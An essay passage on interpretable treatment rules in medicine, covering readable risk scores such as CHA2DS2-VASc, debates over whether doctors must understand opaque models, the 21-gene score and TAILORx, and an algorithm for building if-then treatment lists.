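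When a rule is readable, people can see where it conflicts with medical knowledge. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, built from the records of 14,199 patients. Each feature had its own curve, and the curve for asthma showed a lower risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had treated these patients aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have given patients with asthma lower priority. The researchers found the error because they could inspect the curve for asthma separately.

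Explanations of a flexible model come from a second method. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* (Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ones. SHAP takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the patient's features. LIME alters the inputs slightly, records how the predictions change and fits a simple model to the results.

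Either method can mislead a prescriber if used to explain the wrong quantity. In the invented trial, 55% of all patients respond to A, compared with 60% of smokers under 60. An explanation of that 60% would start from 55%, add 15 points for being under 60 and subtract 10 for smoking. Smoking is only prognostic, so it gives no reason to choose one drug over the other. The prescriber needs an explanation of the 20-point difference between the drugs, which comes entirely from age.

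Lipton also warns that developers who adjust explanations to please users may produce plausible but misleading ones. People's explanations of their own decisions can also mislead, because how someone reaches a decision may differ from how they later justify it.

### Hard cases

A decision tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 leaves, too many to read in practice, but a doctor treating one patient answers only ten questions and could write the whole path in the notes. Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the size of a single calculation. The difference matters when a patient's condition changes, because a new answer to the first question would move the patient to the other half of the tree, with up to 512 leaves that the doctor may never have looked at. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less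 transparent than a compact neural network.

A rule can also be short but hard to interpret clinically. "Chemotherapy if the gene score is above 50" has one condition, and a doctor can apply it once the laboratory reports the score. But the rule doesn't show why those genes matter, so the doctor cannot compare it with known physiology. Doctors already use scores of this kind, such as the 21-gene score in breast cancer. Lipton's decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, would exclude a rule whose only input is an engineered score.

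Doctors also use formulas that they never read. Websites such as MDCalc calculate a score from the details a doctor enters, so a long formula is as convenient to use as a short one. Even a readable rule can contain such a formula. "Canagliflozin if kidney function is normal" takes one line, but laboratories usually estimate kidney function with an equation that raises the blood creatinine level to a power and adjusts for age. Doctors rarely work out this equation by hand, although anyone can look it up. They can still predict which way the result will move, because they know that a higher creatinine level generally means worse kidney function.

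### A readable score in dispute

The point score CHA2DS2-VASc helps doctors decide which patients with atrial fibrillation should take an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding. Its name is an abbreviation of its items. A woman of 70 with high blood pressure scores 3:

| Item | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 | 0 |
| Hypertension | 1 | 1 |
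| Age 75 or over | 2 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0 |
| Previous stroke, mini-stroke or other clot | 2 | 0 |
| Vascular disease | 1 | 0 |
| Age 65–74 | 1 | 1 |
| Female sex | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 |

In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) proposed dropping the point for sex, unless doctors have another locally validated score. On the shorter score, CHA2DS2-VA, this patient has 2 points, the same as a man of her age with high blood pressure. The ESC recommends an anticoagulant for patients with 2 or more points and asks doctors to consider it for those with 1.

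The change does not alter the advice for her, because earlier guidelines had set the threshold one point higher for women than for men, which cancelled out the extra point. The ESC argues that the score without sex had therefore been in use all along. It adds that female sex modifies the risk of stroke at older ages and is not a risk factor in its own right. It also says that the extra point complicated practice and did not account for people who are non-binary, transgender or taking sex hormones.

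*Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* (2025) objects to removing the sex point on the grounds that women have a higher risk of stroke even after allowing for other risk factors, and that doctors' undertreatment of women was one reason for the point. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* (2025) reports that, among patients with atrial fibrillation who had had a stroke, 11 of 81 women but only 1 of 80 men scored 1 or less without the sex point. A study of only stroke patients does not show how often women with low scores go on to have a stroke. Those 11 women would also have been in the same treatment categories under the earlier guidelines, which set a higher threshold for women.

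Larger datasets mostly support the ESC. In British records of 195,719 patients, *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* found no difference between the sexes among lower-risk patients. Women had more strokes than men among patients with 2 or more points, but those women already qualify for treatment. *Female Sex Is Not a Uniform Risk Factor in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) found no difference under the age of 75 in patients without other risk factors, and a modest increase in women aged 75 or over, who already score 2 for age. The extra point for women may have been more useful in the past. *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men* describes a Finnish comparison of 144,879 patients in which the score that included sex predicted strokes better in 2007–2008, but its advantage later shrank.

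Doctors could argue about the point for sex because they could see exactly how much it added to the score. In a flexible model, sex might interact with dozens of other features, and critics would have to run the model on pairs of patients who differed only in sex to find out how much it mattered. But researchers couldn't settle the argument just by reading the score. They needed data on thousands of patients, as they would to check a flexible model.

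Other items are open to similar objections. The ESC acknowledges that it uses age cut-offs for practicality although risk rises continuously with age, so a patient gains a point on their 75th birthday. The score omits kidney disease and cancer, which recent studies have linked to clots. It also predicts strokes only modestly. In the British study, the probability that a patient who has a stroke scores higher than one who does not ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 over the years, compared with 0.5 by chance, and was similar with and without the sex point.

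The score predicts the risk of stroke, not which drug works better. Suppose an anticoagulant halves that risk. Among 200 patients with a 4% annual risk, it would prevent four strokes a year, but among 200 with a 1% risk, it would prevent only one. A risk score can identify who has most to gain only if the proportional reduction is similar across patients. Even then, it leaves out the harm from bleeding. The ESC itself says it is unclear whether using such scores to select patients is beneficial.

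The ESC's separate rule for choosing between anticoagulants is just as readable. The ESC prefers direct oral anticoagulants, such as apixaban, to warfarin and related drugs unless the patient has a mechanical heart valve or moderate-to-severe mitral stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. Both features are predictive. Researchers stopped trials of two direct anticoagulants in patients with mechanical valves because patients taking them had more clots than those taking warfarin-type drugs.

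### Measures of interpretability

Many researchers measure interpretability by the size of a model. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures a decision tree by its depth, its number of leaves, and its total number of questions and leaves. Valente and colleagues collect rules from many trees and limit each tree to three levels, so no rule has more than three conditions. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine items for human understanding. Trees allowed to grow up to 20 levels deep gave explanations that far exceeded that limit and were also less accurate, though this result comes from early tests without the usual pruning.

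Counts are objective and easy to build into a search, but they don't reflect what the conditions mean, so the gene-score rule would get the best possible count. A count of features also doesn't distinguish a point score from a linear formula with the same features, although a doctor can add whole numbers far more easily than decimals.

Some researchers define interpretability by the form of the model. *Making Accurate and Interpretable Treatment Decisions for Binary Outcomes* (Shen, Geleijnse and Kaptein, 2023) defines interpretable rules as those from a simple family of models, such as decision trees of depth two or logistic regression, a kind of linear formula. In the paper's simulations, the tree uses at most two features for each patient, while the formula uses 12. Both are interpretable by this definition, but only the tree is practical to use by hand.

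Murdoch and colleagues propose a broader framework with three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem, so the same interpretation may be relevant to a statistician but not to a patient.

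The framework treats interpretability as dependent on the reader, but it is harder to apply to treatment rules. A model could predict outcomes accurately from smoking and other prognostic features and still choose drugs no better than chance. Descriptive accuracy does little to distinguish between readable rules, because the reader sees the rules themselves. It is more useful for explanations after the fact, but Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to measure and that researchers often just show a few examples that seem reasonable. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) tries to measure it by how often an interpretation ranks the features correctly and how stable the ranking is. This requires knowing the correct ranking, which researchers do in simulated data but rarely in a comparison of real drugs.

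The most direct way to measure interpretability is to test readers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey in which people had to work out a formula's output and say how the formula behaves when one variable changes. The share of correct answers roughly measures how well readers can apply a formula by hand and predict its behavior.

Such tests do not always favour the shorter rule. Participants in the user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) answered questions about predictions of diabetes risk at least as well with a decision tree as with an if-then list, although the tree was much larger. All of them were familiar with programming, so the result may not apply to doctors. Murdoch and colleagues note that such studies often rely on crowdworkers instead of experts in the field.

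*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) cites a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The rules would have scored well if judged by their number of conditions, but they did not match the experts' experience. For *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016), which concerns a test of mental function, researchers asked clinicians for guidelines before building their models. The resulting criteria were fewer than 20 features, preferably ones that clinicians can verify by eye, and a rationale that the user can easily explain. The existing manual scoring systems had 8 to 15 rules on average, each with one or two features.

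Neither example included a test of whether clinicians could use a rule correctly. Ciobanu-Caraus and colleagues recommend two such tests. In forward simulation, clinicians see a patient's data and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they predict the output after one of the inputs changes. For a treatment rule, researchers could describe a patient to prescribers, ask which drug the rule recommends, then lower the kidney function in the description and ask again. Prescribers could answer every question correctly even if the rule made no physiological sense, as anyone could with the gene-score rule.

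## Whether a doctor must understand a rule to be justified in following it

A prescriber may be able to predict what a rule will recommend without knowing why the recommendation is right. With a flexible model, even the prediction may be out of reach. Some doctors and philosophers conclude that nobody should prescribe on such a basis. Their argument has three premises:

1. Prescribers must answer for their choices.
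2. Answering for a choice means giving reasons that bear on this particular patient.
3. A rule whose workings are hidden supplies no such reasons.

Prescribers should therefore not rely on a rule whose workings are hidden. This argument applies mainly to flexible models that nobody can understand, because a company that keeps a simple rule secret could solve the problem by publishing it.

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) defends what he calls the Explanation View, which holds that clinicians may use an opaque model's output only if they also get an explanation of why the model produced it. The rival Validation View requires only that the model has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices must pass. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025)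 reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time.

### Answering for a prescription

Few people dispute that prescribers must answer for their choices, and regulators and courts require it. People disagree about how this duty is affected when prescribers can't see how a rule works.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that whether a doctor can interpret a model affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. They imagine a model that has outperformed the alternatives in tests but misdiagnoses COVID-19 as a common cold, so a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. In one version, the doctor cannot interpret the model. In the other, she fully understands its faulty reasoning and follows it anyway. She seems more to blame in the second version, and the two differ only in how interpretable the model is, so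 interpretability must matter to accountability.

The example supports that conclusion, but it does not show that the first doctor did anything wrong. The second doctor is more to blame because she ignored a fault she could see. A doctor who cared only about avoiding blame might prefer the opaque model, which is one reason to worry about who would be held responsible for its mistakes.

Yoon and colleagues also describe an American lawsuit over a young woman who died after her doctor prescribed two contraindicated weight-loss drugs that a decision-support program had recommended. A medical expert said the doctor had failed to act as a judicious intermediary between the program and the patient. The court first ruled for the doctor and the software company, finding that the expert knew too little about programming, but an appeal succeeded. The doctor did not need to understand the program to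 spot this error, because the fault lay in the prescription itself.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that doctors already take responsibility for using machines they cannot fully explain, such as MRI scanners. Blackman and Veerapen reject that comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They instead compare opaque models with clinical guidelines, in which about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. But a guideline, unlike a bare recommendation from a model, usually gives a rationale that a doctor can dispute.

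### Reasons about this patient

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, defends the premise that doctors owe each patient reasons about that patient's case. He argues that effective and respectful care requires that doctors can explain their recommendations. An explanation helps patients choose between treatments and continue one that has unpleasant side effects. It also helps the doctor judge whether something prescribed for a side effect would undermine the treatment.

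Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque model if she can confirm its suggestion independently, much as a writer checks a spellchecker's correction. She may also use one when a patient's condition is so desperate that the possible benefit clearly outweighs the loss in care.

Holm bases the requirement on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. He borrows an example in which an opaque model ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the model's accuracy, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm accepts that validation alone may be enough for decisions that doctors and patients do not share.

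Chan and Holm want, among other things, information about outcomes, such as this woman's chance of recurrence after each operation. A flexible model can supply that, but her doctor still cannot say which facts about her make the larger operation better. Whether this makes the recommendation unjustified depends on what counts as a reason.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that much of medicine could not meet a demand for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Evidence that patients get better justifies such prescriptions. The theory of how a drug works often has less support than the trial results it is meant to explain.

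Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials showed that it didn't. In another of London's examples, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates.

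London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a trial's result for a patient's age and other illnesses may not be able to say how she did it, and an equally qualified colleague might reach a different answer. If an opaque model is more accurate, choosing a simpler one puts patients at risk. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if there is no evidence of a compensating benefit.

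He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks for which researchers have validated it. Good performance on old data is not enough for him, so he also wants researchers to compare the model with standard care, in prospective trials that measure outcomes patients care about, before doctors use it. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) objects that an accurate model may not improve patients' health, because people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement. His proposal partly answers this objection, because a trial of doctors using the model would measure that response too.

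Chan replies that lithium differs from an opaque model because a doctor knows why she chose lithium for her patient, even if she doesn't know how it works. If the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnic group, she can take that into account. With an opaque model, she doesn't know which facts about the patient produced the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can still compare the patient with the people in the model's training data.

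Chan's distinction matters for treatment rules. In the invented trial, nobody may know why drug A works better in younger patients, but a doctor who follows the age rule knows that she chose A because the patient is under 60. London's examples show that she does not need to understand the biology, but not that she can be ignorant of which feature decided the choice.

### Reliability as a justification

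Durán and Jongsma offer a theory of why a doctor might not need to understand a rule to be justified in following it. Under computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their hypothetical example, medical staff may trust the chemotherapy dose a program calculates because the program is reliable, even if nobody can retrace the calculation.

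The theory compares two explanations of a good record. If a reliable process produced the earlier results, the next ones are more likely to be trustworthy than if the earlier results were luck. Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish reliability from luck:

- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether results reflect the core of the model or an artefact of its assumptions;
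- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts reliabilism, which relies on evidence from outside the algorithm, with the demand for transparency, which it calls internal because it looks for justification inside the algorithm. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends reliabilism to doctors and models working together. It treats their ability to do better together than either would alone as one more sign of reliability.

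Durán and Jongsma also argue that when a second program produces a heat map or a decision tree to explain the first program's output after the fact, a doctor still needs a reason to believe that the second program is right. This objection does not apply to a readable rule, because the doctor reads the rule itself. Durán and Jongsma also describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which seems to conflict with their claim that reliabilism does not require transparency.

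A harder question for the theory is which cases to count when judging an algorithm's reliability. An algorithm can be reliable for patients overall but unreliable for a small group of them. Its overall reliability would then give a doctor treating someone in that group a good reason to trust a bad recommendation.

### The 21-gene score

Doctors already defend some treatment decisions by citing a validated score. One example is the 21-gene recurrence score, which combines the activity of 16 cancer-related genes and five reference genes in a breast tumour into a number from 0 to 100. The formula is public. Genes linked to cell division raise the score, and genes linked to the oestrogen receptor lower it. But no doctor could work out from the formula whether a woman with a score of 18 needs chemotherapy.

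The TAILORx trial, whose main results Joseph Sparano and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled women with hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers randomly assigned 6,711 women who scored from 11 to 25 on a 21-gene test of recurrence risk to hormone therapy alone or hormone therapy with chemotherapy. The estimated nine-year rate of survival without a recurrence or a new invasive cancer was 83.3% on hormone therapy alone and 84.3% with chemotherapy. Overall survival was 93.9% and 93.8%, respectively.

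A doctor can therefore tell a woman of 62 with a score of 18 that chemotherapy made almost no difference to women with scores like hers. This reason is about the patient, because it depends on her own tumour and would not apply if her score were 40. The doctor could have given the same reason if the developers had kept the formula's weights secret, because TAILORx would have produced the same results. So the premise that a hidden rule supplies no reasons about the patient is too strong.

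The score also shows how much evidence such a reason requires. TAILORx compared two treatments in thousands of women over many years. A flexible model that chooses among five classes of diabetes drug would require trials covering many more combinations of patients and drugs. Even TAILORx could not show how women with a score of 26 or more would have fared without chemotherapy, because all of them were assigned it. The evidence for giving them chemotherapy comes largely from applying the score to stored tumour samples from an earlier trial.

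The results also differed by age, which the average doesn't show. Among women aged 50 or under with scores from 16 to 25, chemotherapy did seem to bring some benefit. This may be because chemotherapy can stop the ovaries from working, which deprives the tumour of oestrogen. If so, some younger women could get the same benefit from drugs that suppress the ovaries, without chemotherapy. Doctors can act on the trial without knowing the mechanism, but knowing it might give their patients a better option.

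### Mistakes that a reader can catch

The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death is the standard example of an error that people found by reading a model's rules. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe an earlier project in which a neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the other models. A separate program, trained on the same records to produce readable rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and decided against using it on patients, because it might also have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma error, because patients with asthma did die less often there, thanks to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues later built a model whose separate curves doctors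 could inspect and correct.

London draws a different lesson, that a model should be validated for the exact decision it will inform. A model trained on these records gives a prognosis, the risk of death under usual care, and for that purpose it was right about asthma. Deciding whom to admit is a causal question. In the terms used for treatment rules, it depends on the conditional effect of admission, which the model was never built to estimate.

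London is right about the problem, but his remedy has a drawback. A trial that let the model decide who went home could have exposed the error only by endangering patients with asthma, and with few of them in the trial, the average result might still have looked good. Reading the rule exposed the error without putting patients at risk. But readers recognised the mistake only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If a search found a previously unknown subgroup, they would have no such knowledge to check it against. Experiments are needed to measure how often doctors catch errors in practice.

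Yoon and colleagues extend the argument to bias. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw that could not be seen in its accuracy figures and was found through an explanation. Their medical example is an algorithm, biased against Black patients, that insurers applied to millions of Americans. Researchers used large, detailed datasets to discover the bias without seeing inside the algorithm. Yoon and colleagues say that access to its logic would have made this much easier. The case shows that outsiders can find bias in a hidden rule if they have the data and think to look for it.

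The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) accepts much of the case against explaining a model after the fact but draws the opposite conclusion from Durán and Jongsma. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong" at least some of the time, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. She therefore wants developers to build interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions.

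Rudin also denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. Blackman and Veerapen report one argument for her view, that some of the most impressive models fit the quirks of their test data, while a model constrained by medical knowledge may perform more consistently in new hospitals. They reply that the best interpretable model cannot beat the best model overall, because interpretable models are among the candidates. That is true by definition, but developers never have the best possible model, only the ones they managed to build from limited data, and a constraint can improve those.

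Holm defends after-the-fact explanations against Rudin's criticism by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which explains the behaviour of real gases even though it simplifies it. A simplified account of a model could likewise explain the model's behaviour. The comparison holds only if researchers have tested where the simplified account fails, as physicists have for the gas law.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

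Unlike a lithium tablet, which contains the same substance in every hospital, a model can perform differently when the hospital, the equipment or the patients change. Blackman and Veerapen quote the philosopher Thomas Grote's example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed experts during development but could not grade many images in a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* (Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues, 2020) explains that tests on historical data guarantee a model's performance only if the process that generates the data stays the same. Developers may also update the software, so the version in use may not be the one that researchers tested.

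Defenders of validation reply that hospitals can test a model on their own patients before using it and keep checking it afterwards. Vollmer and colleagues include regular reassessment among their 20 questions for developers, and London also calls for continuing audits. Readable rules need the same checks because they can also become outdated, as the sex point in the CHA2DS2-VASc stroke score may have.

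But monitoring a treatment rule is harder than monitoring a diagnostic model. A hospital can check a diagnosis against a later biopsy, but it never sees how a patient would have done on the other drug. If doctors always follow the rule, similar patients all receive the same drug, and the hospital has no comparison group. It would have to keep randomising some patients, or use cases where doctors departed from the rule and assume the doctors had no unrecorded reason to do so. Outcomes may also take years to appear, as they did in TAILORx.

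A trial average may also fail to apply to the patient at hand. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling unwell and mildly confused. An opaque model rates her risk from sepsis as low, and she later goes into septic shock. The model gave great weight to a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis, but she had been taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart.

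Drug trials have the same limitation, since patients in ordinary practice often differ from those in trials. But a doctor who knew that the low rating depended on heart rate would have had a reason to discount it. This is a problem for Blackman and Veerapen's argument that a doctor with other knowledge can combine it with an opaque recommendation, while a doctor without such knowledge couldn't assess an explanation anyway. The doctor in the sepsis case knows what beta-blockers do, but she can't tell how much that should change her view of the rating unless she knows what the rating was based on.

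A doctor might not need to see all of a model's workings. If a list of its inputs included heart rate but not current medication, she would have reason to doubt its output for patients on beta-blockers, which slow the heart. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes a related point against requiring understanding: users should ideally know in which kinds of cases a tool is more likely to be wrong, and they learn this from measurements of its performance, not from explanations. Such measurements help with patients on beta-blockers if someone has tested the model on them, but probably nobody has tested it on patients with a rare combination of illnesses and drugs.

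### Relying on a rule and choosing for a patient

Much of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a doctor is justified in relying on a rule at all, which depends on how patients fare when doctors follow it. The second is whether a treatment is right for a particular patient, which also depends on whether the evidence covers someone like her, what else the doctor knows about her, and what she wants.

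Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable algorithm justifies believing its result, but not automatically acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. For the sake of safety, one doctor who accepts the prediction may give antibiotics at once, while another who accepts it may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Holm agrees that no prediction can settle what to do, because the decision also depends on the patient's values.

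A rule that aims for the lowest blood glucose might recommend pioglitazone for a heavy patient who badly wants to avoid gaining weight. Her doctor can rely on the rule's estimate and still prescribe sitagliptin, and can justify this choice without knowing how the rule works. On this point, London and Holm disagree less than they seem to. Validation can give a doctor a reason to consult the rule, and talking with the patient can provide the other reasons needed to justify the treatment.

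Philosophers have recently drawn a similar distinction between explaining a recommendation and justifying it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) distinguishes the reasons that actually led to a decision from the reasons that make it right. Explanations produced after the fact are meant to give the first kind but fail to. The paper argues that a justification needs only the second kind, so people can trust a justifiable model that nobody can explain. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, and for people's ability to contest the decision, than seeing how the algorithm works.

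Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, are more cautious, comparing a program that generates justifications to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. A skilled rhetorician could make a convincing case for a bad decision, so patients would learn little from hearing a convincing one. Similarly, a language model could find a plausible physiological reason for whichever drug a treatment rule recommended. A justification helps only if the program, or the doctor, would fail to find one when the recommendation was wrong.

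The distinction does not resolve every disagreement. Lim and colleagues describe the dilemma of a doctor who favours treatment X when a validated but opaque model recommends Y. If she keeps to X, she knowingly does what is probably worse for the patient. If she switches, she abandons her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it, which they see as a loss of integrity.

Suppose that a doctor and a model each choose between two drugs for 100 patients. Both pick the better drug for 75 patients and the worse one for 5. In the 20 cases where they disagree, the model is right in 15 and the doctor in 5. A doctor who always defers to the model gets 90 right, compared with 80 if she always keeps to her own choice. An explanation could raise the total to 95, but only if it helped her recognise the five cases in which she was right and the model was wrong. It would lower the total if it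 led her to reject good recommendations more often than bad ones. Lim and colleagues therefore claim only that transparency is one reason to prefer a model, and that greater accuracy could outweigh it.

Another disagreement is about what doctors owe a patient who has been harmed. Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish the ordinary uncertainty of medicine from opacity that designers build into a system. A doctor who misjudged a case can be questioned about her reasoning, but nobody may be able to reconstruct why an opaque model rated a patient as low risk. They therefore presume that using such models in high-risk care is wrong if it foreseeably prevents doctors from accounting for their decisions, although they accept that large clinical benefits can count in favor of using them. A defender of validation could reply that the hospital owes the patient an honest account of the model's known error rate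 and its reasons for using the model. Better data would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether an explanation has value apart from its effect on health.

The disagreement between Rudin and London is more open to evidence. Rudin objects to using an opaque model where an interpretable one performs as well, and London objects to giving up accuracy that would help patients. They could agree about any given rule once someone measured how much worse patients would do if doctors used an interpretable one instead.

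## How a requirement for readable rules limits the subgroup search

Nobody can say what a readable rule costs patients without first finding a good one. The usual approach is to decide which kinds of rule are acceptable before the search begins, and then to look only among those. Let Π stand for the set of acceptable rules and V̂(d) for the estimated value of a rule d. The search returns

d̂ = arg max V̂(d), over all d in Π,

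which means the acceptable rule with the highest estimated value.

Without a restriction, the best rule follows the sign of the conditional effect τ(x), but the best rule that meets a restriction may give some patients the wrong drug. Suppose drug A is better whenever 12 − 0.2 × age + 0.1 × (BMI − 30) is above zero, but Π contains only rules with a single cut-off. The search might return "A if under 60, otherwise B". A man of 58 with a BMI of 20 would then get A although B is better for him (the formula gives −0.6), and a woman of 62 with a BMI of 36 would get B although A is slightly better for her.

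### Estimating the value of each candidate

To compare candidates, researchers need to estimate the value of rules that no doctor has followed. Zhang and colleagues combine each patient's actual outcome, y, with two other quantities. One is m, a model's prediction of the patient's outcome on the treatment that the rule assigns. The other is p, the probability that a patient with these characteristics receives that treatment. V̂(d) is the average over all patients of

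- m + (y − m)/p, if the patient took the treatment that the rule assigns;
- m, if the patient took something else.

In the invented trial, for example, the rule assigns A to the younger patients. Half of them took A, and 70% of those who took it responded. The table counts a response as 1 and shows each patient's contribution under a model that correctly predicts a 70% response rate and under one that wrongly predicts 50%.

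| Younger patients | Share | Contribution if m = 0.7 | Contribution if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took A and responded | 35% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Took A and did not respond | 15% | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Took B | 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both averages equal the true response rate. The wrong model underestimates everyone by 20 points, but the patients who took A do better than it predicted, and dividing their surplus by p also corrects the underestimate for the patients who took B. If the model is right, the differences between y and m average to zero, so an error in p does not bias the estimate. Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the model or p is right. In a randomised trial the researchers set p, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it in large samples.

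### Building an if-then list

Zhang and colleagues accept only if-then lists as rules and allow ten forms of condition. Two forms use a single feature, which must be above a cut-off in one form and at or below it in the other. The other eight use two features, each above or below its own cut-off; four join them with AND and four with OR. Zhang and colleagues exclude weighted sums like the linear formula above, on the grounds that cut-offs are more common in clinical practice.

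There are still far too many lists to try them all, so the algorithm adds one line at a time:

1. Estimate the value of giving everyone the same treatment, and keep the best treatment.
2. Try every allowed condition with every pair of treatments, and find the one-line list with the highest estimated value.
3. Keep the new line only if it raises the estimated value by more than 1.645 times the standard error of the gain. Otherwise stop.
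4. Write the list in both directions. "A if under 60, otherwise B" and "B if 60 or over, otherwise A" treat everyone alike, but the next line will divide only the patients left over, who are the older ones in one version and the younger ones in the other.
5. Add further lines to each version in the same way, until no line passes the test or the list reaches a maximum length, such as ten lines.
6. Choose the finished list with the highest estimated value.

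In an invented example that accompanies the algorithm, the best single treatment has a value of 10. The best first line raises this to 15, and the gain of 5 exceeds the 3.3 that the test requires. In one direction, the best second line would add only 1, so that branch of the search stops. In the other direction, it adds 3, which is more than the required 2.3. A third line would add 2 in one direction, where the test requires 2.8, and 2.5 in the other, where it requires 2.6. The search therefore ends with two lines and a value of 18, although a longer list had an estimated value of 20.5. The test keeps the list short and guards against lines that only fit noise, but its standard error does not account for each line being chosen as the best of many.

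The algorithm's last step reduces the number of measurements. Suppose treatment B suits patients who have poor kidney function or a positive result on an expensive blood test, and treatment A suits everyone else. One list reads "B if kidney function is poor; otherwise B if the blood test is positive; otherwise A", and another reads "A if kidney function is normal and the blood test is negative; otherwise B". Both lists give any particular patient the same treatment. But if 40% of patients have poor kidney function, the first list requires an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 measurements per patient, while the second requires 2, assuming that doctors measure everything in a line before they apply it. The algorithm compares the equivalent lists and returns the one that requires the fewest measurements on average. Researchers can also give more weight to tests that are risky or burdensome.

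Zhang and colleagues applied the algorithm to a trial in chronic depression that compared the antidepressant nefazodone, psychotherapy and the two combined. They had complete data on 647 patients, with 50 features recorded before treatment. The resulting rule uses four of them:

1. If the score for physical symptoms of anxiety is above 1 and the score for slowed thought and movement is above 2, give nefazodone.
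2. Otherwise, if the overall anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, give psychotherapy.
3. Otherwise, give both.

A regression on the same data gave a rule that performed somewhat better but needed a weighted sum of 24 features. The short list also has a possible rationale. Patients with strong physical anxiety and slowed thinking may gain little from psychotherapy. On the other hand, psychotherapy is a main treatment for anxiety, and nefazodone can disturb sleep. A psychiatrist can dispute each of these claims. However, the rationale came after the rule, and someone could probably have found one for a different rule too.

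Clinical judgement and a restricted search can also produce nearly the same rule. Gail and Simon used judgement to choose age and progesterone receptor level for their breast cancer rule. Given five features to choose from in data from the same trial, the algorithm selected the same two, and its rule matches theirs for 92% of the patients.

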